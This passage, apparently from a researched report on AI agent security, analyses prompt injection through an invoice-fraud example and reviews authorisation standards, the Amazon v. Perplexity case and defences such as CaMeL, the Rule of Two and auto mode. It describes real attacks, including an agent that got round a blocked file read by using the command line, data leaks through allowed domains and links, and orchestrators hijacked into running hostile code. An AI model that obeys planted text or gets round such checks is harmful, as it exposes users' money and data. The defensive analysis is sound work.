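*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026), from the security company Forcepoint, describes ten injections on live websites. The most serious gives an agent step-by-step directions to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique as a weapon and that text shared between sites suggests organised tools. The examples only partly support these conclusions. One asks for a poem about corn, another asks for the word "cows" in every summary, and a third is labelled a joke. A fourth, supposedly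 meant to steal secret keys, also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise. Sewani doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint searched and names no victim. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares Forcepoint's report with another team's, notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Unit 42, the research group of another security vendor, Palo Alto Networks, found a stronger sign of criminal intent in a page selling fake "military glasses". The page contained 24 separate injections aimed at AI systems that check advertisements. The seller had hidden approval instructions in tiny type, off-screen text, image code and a script that assembled the text after the page had loaded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an advertisement checker in actual use.

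All three companies sell or build defences against these attacks, so they have some reason to stress the danger. Their evidence shows that people are attempting such attacks, mostly with crude methods, but doesn't show how often they succeed.

### Can training solve it?

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fixed in the way SQL injection was. Every defence inside the model is an attempt to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. Willison made a similar point in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), where he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks, but not this one.

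Results from the 2026 competition support a more optimistic view. The least resistant model failed about 17 times as often as the most resistant one, though both process everything as one sequence of tokens, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how often attacks succeed. Perfect separation of instructions from data may also be too strict a standard, since people sometimes fail at it too, as when an accounts clerk pays a false invoice.

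The two positions are compatible, because a parameterised query rules out an attack for every possible input, whereas training lowers the success rate on inputs that resemble those in the tests. This difference matters more as the number of agents grows. If 10,000 agents read a page whose text has an independent 0.5% chance of working on each, the attack will work on about 50 of them on average. In practice, copies of the same model tend to react to the same text in the same way, more so than human clerks would, so the attack may work on almost none of the agents or almost all of them.

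Training could still make the remaining risk acceptable for many uses. An occasional false summary is tolerable in an assistant that summarises web pages, but errors are much less acceptable in one that pays invoices. David C recommends that designers assume the attacker can use every tool the model can call, and limit the damage with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the remaining risk is still too high, he suggests the task may not suit a language model.

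## Whose authority an agent uses when it calls a tool

When the assistant in the invoice example paid the wrong account, every check at the bank worked. The assistant had sent its request with an access token, a string of characters that software presents in place of a password. The bank first authenticated the caller, which means establishing who it is. The token was genuine and had not been stolen, since the user had connected the assistant to the account. The bank then checked authorisation, which is whether this caller may perform this action on this resource. The user had allowed the assistant to make payments from the user's account, so the bank sent €4,200 to the account ending in 884.

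The user never wanted this payment, but neither check tests for that. The bank's records show what the assistant may do in general. The user's request to pay the paper supplier is only in the assistant's context, next to the attacker's note, and the bank never sees that context.

### Hardy's confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes this kind of failure in a story he called nearly true. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let the compiler write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output replaced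 the billing records.

The operating system accepted any file that either the user could write or the compiler could write for its own work. For names the user had typed, it should have accepted only files the user could write, but it couldn't distinguish those names from the compiler's own. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. Instead of typing a name, users would pass the compiler a capability for a file they could already write to, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass.

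Much of this carries over to agents. The assistant has authority over the user's money, the account number comes from someone who has none, and the bank checks only the assistant. *Joint agency AI guidance*, a blog post about several government agencies' joint security guidance, describes a version closer to Hardy's, in which a user with few permissions manipulates an agent with many. For example, a clerk who can't open the salary files might ask a personnel agent that can.

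The compiler followed fixed rules, however, so its programmers could have protected the billing file with one extra check on one file name. No such check in an agent's code would be enough, because the attacker persuades the agent in ordinary language and can always rephrase. The agent's actions are also not fixed in advance. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that agents may try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected.

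Checking the user's own rights would not have stopped the invoice fraud either, because the user is allowed to pay any account. A capability would have to permit payment only to the account ending in 310. But the user gave the job to an assistant partly to avoid looking up the account number. If the assistant reads the number from the attachment and requests a capability for it, the attacker still chooses the account.

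### From a borrowed password to a chain of agents

The quickest way to give an agent access is to share the user's password with it, or to run it on the user's computer under their account. The bank's log will then record that the user paid €4,200, without distinguishing the assistant's payments from the user's own. The assistant can also do everything else the user can, such as close the account, because a password can't grant only some of the user's permissions. According to NIST, this kind of sharing has quickly become common. The August post also criticises long-lived API keys, which are fixed secrets that programs use to call a service. A key doesn't prove who is presenting it, so anyone who finds one in a configuration file or a log can use it.

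OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, lets the user grant access without sharing the password. For the invoice assistant it would typically work as follows:

1. The assistant sends the user's browser to the bank with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes, such as reading transactions and making payments.
2. The user logs in at the bank, so the assistant never sees the password, and approves the list.
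3. The bank sends back a one-time code through the browser, and the assistant exchanges it for an access token.
4. The assistant presents the token with each request. The bank checks that the token is genuine and still valid, and that its scopes cover the request.

The bank now knows which application is acting, for which user, with which permissions and until when. The user can withdraw the token without changing the password. But a scope is usually a fixed label, such as "make payments", that doesn't specify the amount or the payee.

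An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application ask for narrower permission, for example to make one payment of €4,200 to a particular account. The assistant fills in the request from the attachment, so this would help with the false invoice only if the user knew or looked up the right number and noticed the wrong one on the approval screen. Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. It does nothing against the false invoice, because the legitimate assistant made the payment with its own token.

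An agent can also have its own identity, linked to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. One candidate is SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running software. NIST argues that every agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. A bank could then let the user pay any amount while limiting the assistant to €1,000 a day, and could cut off one assistant without affecting the others. But the identity belongs to the software, so it doesn't change when the assistant reads a hostile note. The log would record which agent made the payment and which user it worked for, but not whose text caused it.

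Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the assistant hands the payment to a second agent, run by a payment company, and that agent calls the bank. If the assistant simply passes on its token, the log will name the assistant for something the payment agent did. A better design issues a new token at each step, naming the new agent and granting no more than the previous token did. If A₀ is the set of actions the user may perform, and Aₖ is the set that the k-th agent in the chain receives, this means

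A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

Engineers call this narrowing attenuation. The Transaction Tokens specification aims to carry authorisation details through such chains and help ensure that permissions narrow along the way. OAuth's Token Exchange extension (2020) already lets a token list the earlier agents in a chain for the record, but services must not use those entries when they decide on access.

Attenuation prevents a chain of agents from gaining permissions, but it doesn't prevent the task from changing as it is passed along. The assistant describes the job to the payment agent in words. If that description contains the false account number, the money will go to the attacker even if every token in the chain is correct.

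### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for discovering and calling outside tools and data sources. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. MCP mainly uses OAuth to authorise agents and follows the draft of the next version, OAuth 2.1, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026).

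The November 2025 edition of the specification describes the procedure for servers that agents reach over the web. If the agent's software calls a server without a valid token, the server refuses and points to the service that issues tokens. The agent's software then obtains the user's consent and a token for that server. The server must reject tokens meant for any other server, and it must not forward the agent's token to another service. To call a bank, for example, it needs a separate token for the bank.

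These rules prevent one kind of confused deputy, in which a service accepts a token that the user granted for something else. They don't help in the invoice example, because the payment server would receive a token meant for it, with the right scope, from the right assistant.

Authorisation is also optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the user's own computer is supposed to take its credentials from its environment, such as a stored API key. A local set-up can therefore have the same weaknesses as a borrowed password. MCP also lets servers ask the user for more information mid-task, which is called elicitation. NIST points out that elicitation could be used to request a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. MCP includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but developers can ignore it.

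### Permissions for a task that isn't known yet

Least privilege is the rule that an actor gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. For a program that copies the same files every night, an administrator can apply the rule by listing those files. An agent, however, discovers what it needs as it works. To pay the invoice, the assistant needs the mailbox, then the attachment, and then perhaps a login to a website where the supplier now publishes its invoices. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will do.

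An administrator could grant every permission the agent might need. Most of these permissions would go unused in any one task, but an attacker could use all of them. *Joint agency AI guidance* describes how agents get broad permissions at deployment and gain more as developers connect them to further tools, while nobody reviews those permissions.

The alternative is to grant the agent few permissions and let it ask for more. Users who get too many requests start approving them without reading. An attacker can also create the need for a permission. If the planted note says the supplier's bank details have moved to a website, the assistant may correctly report that it needs access to that site to follow the note.

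Permissions can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. An agent that can both read customer records and send email can leak the records, though neither permission alone gives it a direct way to do so. An administrator who reviews 20 permissions one at a time doesn't check the 190 pairs they form. Booth and colleagues raise a related problem with data. When an agent combines several sources, the administrator has to work out how sensitive the result is and whether the user is entitled to see it.

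Even a narrow permission doesn't specify a purpose. Suppose a support agent has permission to send email, and its task is to answer a customer who asked about a late parcel. The same permission would let the agent send the company's customer list to a stranger. The company can restrict the agent to this customer's address, but the agent could still send another customer's order history there. Each further condition rules out some wrong emails, but no set of conditions on the message is equivalent to "to answer this customer", because the purpose depends on the task as well as the message. The bank has the same difficulty, because an identical payment to the account ending in 884 would have been correct if the supplier really had changed banks.

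The concept paper also raises the question of how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. An agent could attach a reason to every tool call, which would help an investigator afterwards but would be a weak security check, because the model that writes the reason has also read the attacker's text. In the invoice example, the model would probably write, mistakenly but without intent to deceive, that it was paying this month's invoice from the paper supplier.

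### NIST's work on agent identity in 2026

The February paper was a draft for public comment, and its material on authorisation is mostly questions. It proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would start inside companies, where an administrator can see both the agents and the systems they use, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

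The standards body OpenID Foundation (2026) described the underlying problem in a response to NIST. People and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity and access systems, but these systems are still maturing.

In its August post, which draws on comments on the paper, NIST argues that agents mostly repeat old mistakes in identity management, such as shared passwords, broad access and too much reliance on human approval, and that organisations should build on the standards they already have. Some readers objected in the comments below the post, and one pointed out that an agent can drift from the authority it originally received even when every identity is known and every single authorisation is valid. The invoice example supports this objection, because better credentials would have identified the assistant more precisely but wouldn't have stopped the payment. The standards are still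 useful, though, because granting an agent less authority limits what an attacker can get from the same trick.

In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten design principles with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the February paper had drawn more than 600 responses, which directly shaped the tenets. The article's summary covers these points:

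- Each agent has an identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people become involved when the stakes rise.
- What an agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A log that the agent cannot alter records its actions and reveals any tampering.

Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy requires four of these protections together: delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic access decisions, which always give the same answer for the same facts. In the invoice example, delegation would identify the assistant and the user it works for. Least privilege could limit the assistant to one payment of at most €5,000, to a supplier the company has paid before and an account already on file. Keeping that rule outside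 the model would prevent the attacker's note from changing it, and a deterministic check would then refuse the account ending in 884 however persuasive the note was. The check would also refuse the new account of a supplier that really had changed banks, so someone would have to confirm that account through another channel.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy every tenet. In August it considered short-lived, tightly scoped tokens already possible, but work on binding a consumer's agent to its user was still at an early stage. The project is due to end with a practice guide containing working examples built from commercial products. The tenets describe what a good system should do, but until NIST has tested such examples, there is little evidence of how well a complete system resists attack.

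### Amazon v. Perplexity

All of these schemes assume that the user is entitled to delegate access, but the owner of a website may disagree. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can use a customer's Amazon account to find and buy products. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

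Amazon argues that permission from a customer isn't permission from Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that, before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. *US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity got around it within 24 hours. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents openly.

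Perplexity had declined to identify the Assistant in its user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify its software. Any program can send any string, so the string does not authenticate the sender, but one that named the Assistant would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

Amazon also claims that security flaws in Comet endanger its customers. This is plausible in general, because an agent that is logged in as a customer and reads text written by strangers is exposed to prompt injection. JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking* reports Perplexity's reply that the suit is an "exclusionary tactic" to protect Amazon's own AI plans. Perplexity says that Amazon wants to stop its customers from choosing an agent, partly because agents don't look at advertisements. The two arguments are compatible, because Amazon can have both a commercial motive and a real security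 concern.

The courts have so far disagreed. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon while the case continued. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found the customers' permission made no difference.

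On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction, in the first federal appeals ruling on how this law applies to AI agents. It held that the customer accesses Amazon with the help of Perplexity's tool, and that Perplexity probably doesn't. If Perplexity doesn't access Amazon's computers, it needs no authorisation under this law, and the court can rule in its favour without deciding Judge Chesney's question of whether a customer may admit an agent that Amazon has refused.

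Much depends on how the Assistant works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Perplexity's servers therefore direct a browser that runs on the customer's computer. According to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon had argued in December 2025 that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving even when it works through the customer's computer. Both descriptions fit an agent whose model and harness run in different places, an arrangement the statute doesn't mention.

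The appeals court limited its decision to the facts of the case and set no general rule for agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon then amended its suit and now says that Perplexity's own servers contradict what the company told the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). If employees used the store themselves, Perplexity could hardly attribute that access to a customer.

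Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that the judge's latest ruling dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Those claims are strong enough to continue, but Amazon has not proved them. If the Assistant works differently on those devices, with Perplexity's servers contacting Amazon directly, the August reasoning may not protect Perplexity there.

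The case also shows an obstacle to the agent identities that NIST wants. A company may want its agent to look like an ordinary customer, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store. Standards can make an agent's identity verifiable, but on the open web its maker also needs a reason to reveal it.

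## Limits enforced outside the model

Even when a user clearly has the right to delegate authority to a model, the model may misuse it after reading hostile text. A designer can assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and let ordinary software decide which of its actions to allow. Dehghantanha describes the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output the surrounding software must validate before executing. This software applies fixed rules to the tool call itself, so an attacker can't get a forbidden call through by rewording the attack and has to find a harmful call that the rules allow.

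### Abilities that are dangerous together

The simplest rules limit which abilities one agent may combine. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea and allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session, which starts with an empty context.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
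|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Exposure to untrusted content | A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
| What the agent can reach | Access to private data | B: it can access sensitive systems or private data |
| What goes out | The ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data | C: it can change state or communicate externally |

EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw described earlier, needed the whole trifecta: a stranger's email, internal documents and an image address that carried data out.

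Willison's list covers only data theft. In the invoice example the attacker takes money, and could do so even if the assistant couldn't send messages. Meta's Rule of Two covers this case because a bank account is a sensitive system and a payment changes its state. The assistant has all three properties, so the rule requires a person or some other reliable check to approve the payment.

Meta considers three limits for an email assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to anything sensitive, or write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The first limit would not protect the invoice assistant, because the attacker was inside the supplier's own mailbox. The second would cut off its access to the bank account, so it couldn't pay anyone. The remaining option is to limit who can receive money.

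An agent's configuration can also change partway through a session. For example, the agent can search the open web first, then gain access to internal systems as it loses its outside connection. The switch has to be one-way because any hostile text from the web stays in the agent's context.

Meta claims to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. An agent that reads web pages and fills in forms could still post spam for an attacker, even if it has no private data.

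Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three parts to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Hostile text can still distort an answer, but the attacker has fewer ways to extract data.

Software can enforce a limit correctly and still let data out, because it is easy to write a rule that allows too much. Claude Cowork, an office agent from Anthropic, could connect only to approved domains. These included Anthropic's own file-upload service, so researchers at PromptArmor were able to get the agent to upload the user's files there, into an attacker's account. Anthropic's Claude chatbot could open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus any links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and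 the links that Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed that route.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

The Rule of Two treats an agent as a single unit, so anything the agent reads might trigger anything it can do. Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent into two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Its results are stored in named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without seeing their contents.

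This stops a planted sentence from calling a tool. It doesn't stop the sentence from changing a value that the quarantined model extracts, such as the address to which the privileged model is about to send a document. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, adds a check for that. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design. Applied to the invoice assistant, it would work like this:

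1. The planning model receives the user's request, without any emails or attachments, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step requires understanding a document, the interpreter gives the document to the reading model, which has no tools and has to answer in a fixed format.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
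4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the arguments with a policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The program might look like this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="paper supplier", subject="invoice")
file    = open_attachment(email)
invoice = ask_reader("Find the amount and the account number", file)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
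```

CaMeL's developers call the tags capabilities, though they are records attached to data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which grant access to a resource. Tags accumulate. If the program computes a value z from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

The account number is therefore still labelled as coming from the attachment after the reading model extracts it. This technique is called information-flow control, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes as labelling data by origin and refusing it at sensitive destinations, such as the payment tool.

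If the attacker uses the note to tell the assistant to email the company's customer list to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no line that sends email and the model that wrote the program never reads the note.

No attacks succeeded against CaMeL on the AgentDojo tasks, but CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that, without an attack, an agent using GPT-4o completed 83.0% of tasks with no defence and 53.6% with CaMeL, about a third fewer. Under attack, it completed 50.0% with no defence and 54.5% with CaMeL, a difference that may be due to chance. The comparison is rough because they couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used the published figures.

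*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a loss of 29 percentage points as comparatively modest, which is hard to justify. Its prediction that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code is plausible, because GPT-4o is an old model.

On this benchmark alone, the filter described earlier that removes suspicious text is the better choice, since it also stopped every attack, with a smaller drop in the number of tasks the agent completed. But the filter is a language model, so new wording may get an attack past it, while an attachment can't add a line to CaMeL's program however it is worded.

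That guarantee covers only what the interpreter tracks. Suppose a program sets a value to "no", then changes it to "yes" if a confidential file mentions a merger. If the file doesn't mention one, the line that changes the value never runs, so the value stays "no" and gets no tag from the file. Yet anyone who knows the program and reads the value learns that the file doesn't mention a merger. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives an example of CaMeL missing such a flow. It also warns that designers often loosen the tracking on purpose to keep a system usable, and that these exceptions are hard to audit.

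Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says, the planning model can't write the steps, because they are in text it isn't allowed to read. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* calls this the "data requires action" failure. Setting up a program according to its manual, the example used earlier, fails for the same reason.

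### A false account number isn't an instruction

CaMeL would not by itself have prevented the €4,200 loss. The attacker's note can't add a payment, but the user's request already requires one. The program gets the account number from the reading model, whose input includes the note, so that model may return the account ending in 884. It would do so even without a note if the attacker had replaced the printed account number with that one.

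The tags can't distinguish the two numbers, because both come from the attachment. If the policy accepts account numbers from attachments, the fraud gets through, but if it rejects them, the assistant can't pay any invoice. Asking the user about each number leaves the user with most of the work.

A better program takes the account number from a register of suppliers that the company keeps, and takes only the amount from the attachment:

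```
supplier = look_up_supplier("paper supplier")
pay(account=supplier.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The attacker can then change only how much the real supplier receives, and a spending limit or a comparison with the original order can catch that. The register also needs protection, because if the assistant can update it from incoming mail, the attacker will first send a notice of new bank details.

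Separating planning from reading stops outside text from choosing the agent's actions, but the text can still contain false data. To catch it, the software needs a second source that the attacker doesn't control, and many tasks have none. For example, a new supplier isn't in the register yet, and a user who asks for a summary of an article usually has nothing to compare it with.

### Permissions written for one task

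CaMeL's program also has trouble when the next step depends on what the agent finds, for instance when the email has no attachment, only a note that the invoice is on the supplier's website. Several later systems let the agent choose its steps as it goes and check each tool call against a policy written for that task.

In *ToolFence* (2026), a separate model call writes the policy from the user's request and a reviewed list of tools before the system reads any outside text. The policy marks which arguments are sensitive, such as the recipient and amount in the paper's example of a tool that sends money. The agent then reads documents and proposes calls as usual. Before each call takes effect, a monitor checks whether the task has reached the stage for that call, whether there is evidence for the arguments, and whether the call stays within the task's scope and budget. *TraceGrant* (2026)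 also requires evidence for sensitive arguments and tracks the remaining budget, so an assistant with a budget of one payment couldn't pay the same invoice twice.

CaMeL fixes the agent's steps in advance, while ToolFence fixes only which calls the agent may make. An agent under ToolFence can therefore go to the supplier's website if the policy allows it, but hostile text can also steer the agent towards any other call the policy allows.

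The user named the supplier but gave no account number. An attachment from the supplier's real address looks like good evidence for the false number it contains. The payment goes through unless the policy accepts recipient account numbers only from the register.

ToolFence also limits the harm from hostile tool descriptions because the monitor uses its own reviewed record of each tool's parameters and effects. A hostile description may still lead the agent to propose a bad call, but it can't change what the monitor permits.

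*Progent* (2025) lets the policy change during the task. In its running example, the agent is at first allowed to search only for emails with a particular sender and subject. After each tool result, a language model proposes new rules for the next step. This handles unexpected situations better than a fixed policy, but the model bases its proposals partly on text that an attacker may have written. Something outside the model has to check the proposals, or the attacker could influence the policy.

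### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can reach. In the readme example, a coding assistant in a sandbox without passwords or a network connection might still run the attacker's program, but there would be little for it to steal and nowhere to send it. NIST suggests tightly controlled containers, a common kind of sandbox, for agents that run on a user's own computer. A sandbox can't stop the invoice fraud, because the assistant needs its connection to the bank.

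Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users have to configure each new ability and that anything requiring the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

The restriction also has to cover every route to a resource. In November 2025, Willison described a test of Google's coding tool Antigravity in which planted text led the agent to search for secret keys. The tool's file reader blocked access to the file containing them, so the agent printed its contents from the command line. If the operating system had denied the agent's account access to the file, both routes would have failed. Willison advises giving coding agents only keys to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key does less damage.

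### Human approval

Meta's rule, CaMeL and many commercial agents rely on a person to decide when the software can't. This works only if the person reads the request. NIST warns of "consent fatigue" and compares it with a login attack in which someone with a stolen password sends the victim repeated confirmation requests until the victim taps "approve". If an agent asks too often, its user can start approving requests without reading them, even when there is no attacker.

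The best figures on user approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

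The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic check called auto mode that replaces most of these requests. But the decline over a session fits NIST's warning, and the artificial setting doesn't easily explain it.

Auto mode uses a second language model to judge each risky action. It blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. People who saw only a few requests a day might do better than the testers did.

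This check is outside the agent but is still a model, so it gives no guarantee. It is protected mainly by reading only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so text planted in a document can't reach it directly. Anthropic concedes that, because of this restriction, the checking model can't determine whether the agent found an item in a tool result or made it up if the user never named it. In the invoice example, it would receive a request to pay the paper supplier and a call that pays the account ending in 884, and it could not detect that the number is wrong.

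Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode. None succeeded. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the extra check's effect. A similar automatic review in OpenAI's Codex reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

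Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent testing. He doubts that any version could catch a malicious software package whose instructions present a harmful download as a normal step in running its tests, because the user asked the agent to run the tests.

Approval works better when people see fewer requests and each one matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some probably reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but users are evidently reading the plans. NIST mentions pre-approved "flight plans" for agents as one way to reduce fatigue. In the invoice example, the software could pay accounts in the register without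 asking, and ask only about new ones. If a company pays 200 invoices a month and three have new account details, the user gets three requests instead of 200, and each can show that the company has never paid that account.

Waiting for approval also slows the work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, although the people who chose it may have been more productive already. For an agent that works overnight, a request for approval can stop the task until morning. Meta acknowledges that its rule fits poorly with this kind of background work.

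### Who writes the rules

All of these systems except the sandbox and auto mode need someone to decide which recipients, sources and amounts are acceptable, and even those two need to be configured. CaMeL's developers list the need to write and maintain policies among its main limitations. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service, and he is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to write such rules.

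Language models can help draft the rules. In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes rules based on the tools' specifications. Records of harmless tasks show which rules are too strict, and records of successful attacks show which conditions are missing. A logic solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of formulas, checks the rules for conflicts and gaps. It returns an example of each one it finds, and the model revises the rules.

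This can make a policy consistent, but a solver can only check the requirements it has been given. If nobody has specified that new bank details need confirmation by phone, the system can produce a policy that has no contradictions but still allows payment to the account ending in 884.

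## How an attack spreads between agents and persists in memory

The limits described so far apply to the tool calls of a single agent. Many systems divide a task among several agents, so text written by one model becomes input for the next. Many also save what they read for later use. An attacker who gets one sentence into such a system may affect agents that never open an email or a web page, and sessions that start weeks later.

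### Trust boundaries in a group of agents

A trust boundary is a point where text or a request passes between parts of a system that deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose a company splits the invoice assistant into a mail agent, which reads messages and attachments, and a payment agent, which can use the bank account. There are three common ways to arrange such agents.

| Arrangement | How it works | Trust boundaries inside the group |
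|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with workers | One agent plans the task, gives steps to the others and uses their reports to decide what happens next | Each report to the orchestrator and each instruction to a worker |
| Chain | Each agent works on the previous agent's output, in a fixed order | Each handover |
| Peers | Agents message each other directly or through a shared channel | Each message an agent reads |

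All three also have outer boundaries where outside text enters an agent's context and where a tool call is sent to the bank. Shared memory adds a boundary wherever an agent writes to it or reads from it. Dehghantanha lists an open message channel with weak authentication as the typical precondition for attacks that cascade through a group of agents.

Authentication alone would not protect the company in the invoice example. The mail agent reads the attachment, including the white text, and reports that the invoice is for €4,200 and the supplier's account ends in 884. The orchestrator never sees the attachment, only the mail agent's report in the usual format. Because the mail agent wrote new text, the report has lost its provenance, the record of where each sentence's information came from.

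### Hijacking the orchestrator

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that outside text can also determine which agent acts next. An orchestrator uses status reports and error messages to decide what to do, so the attack imitates an error message. A user asks the agents to show a file, which contains a false notice that it can only be displayed by running it as a program. The file agent passes this on as an error. To fix it, the orchestrator tells the code-running agent to execute the file, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

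The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four models from 2024. In the main test, the attack used a web page to try to make the group of agents download and run the hostile file. They ran each combination of framework, model, user request and error style ten times, and counted an attack as successful if the group tried to run the file.

| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
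|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper reports averages of 45% to 64% per set-up, although simple averages of the figures range from 48.5% to 76.5%. Fixing the order of the agents gave no protection.

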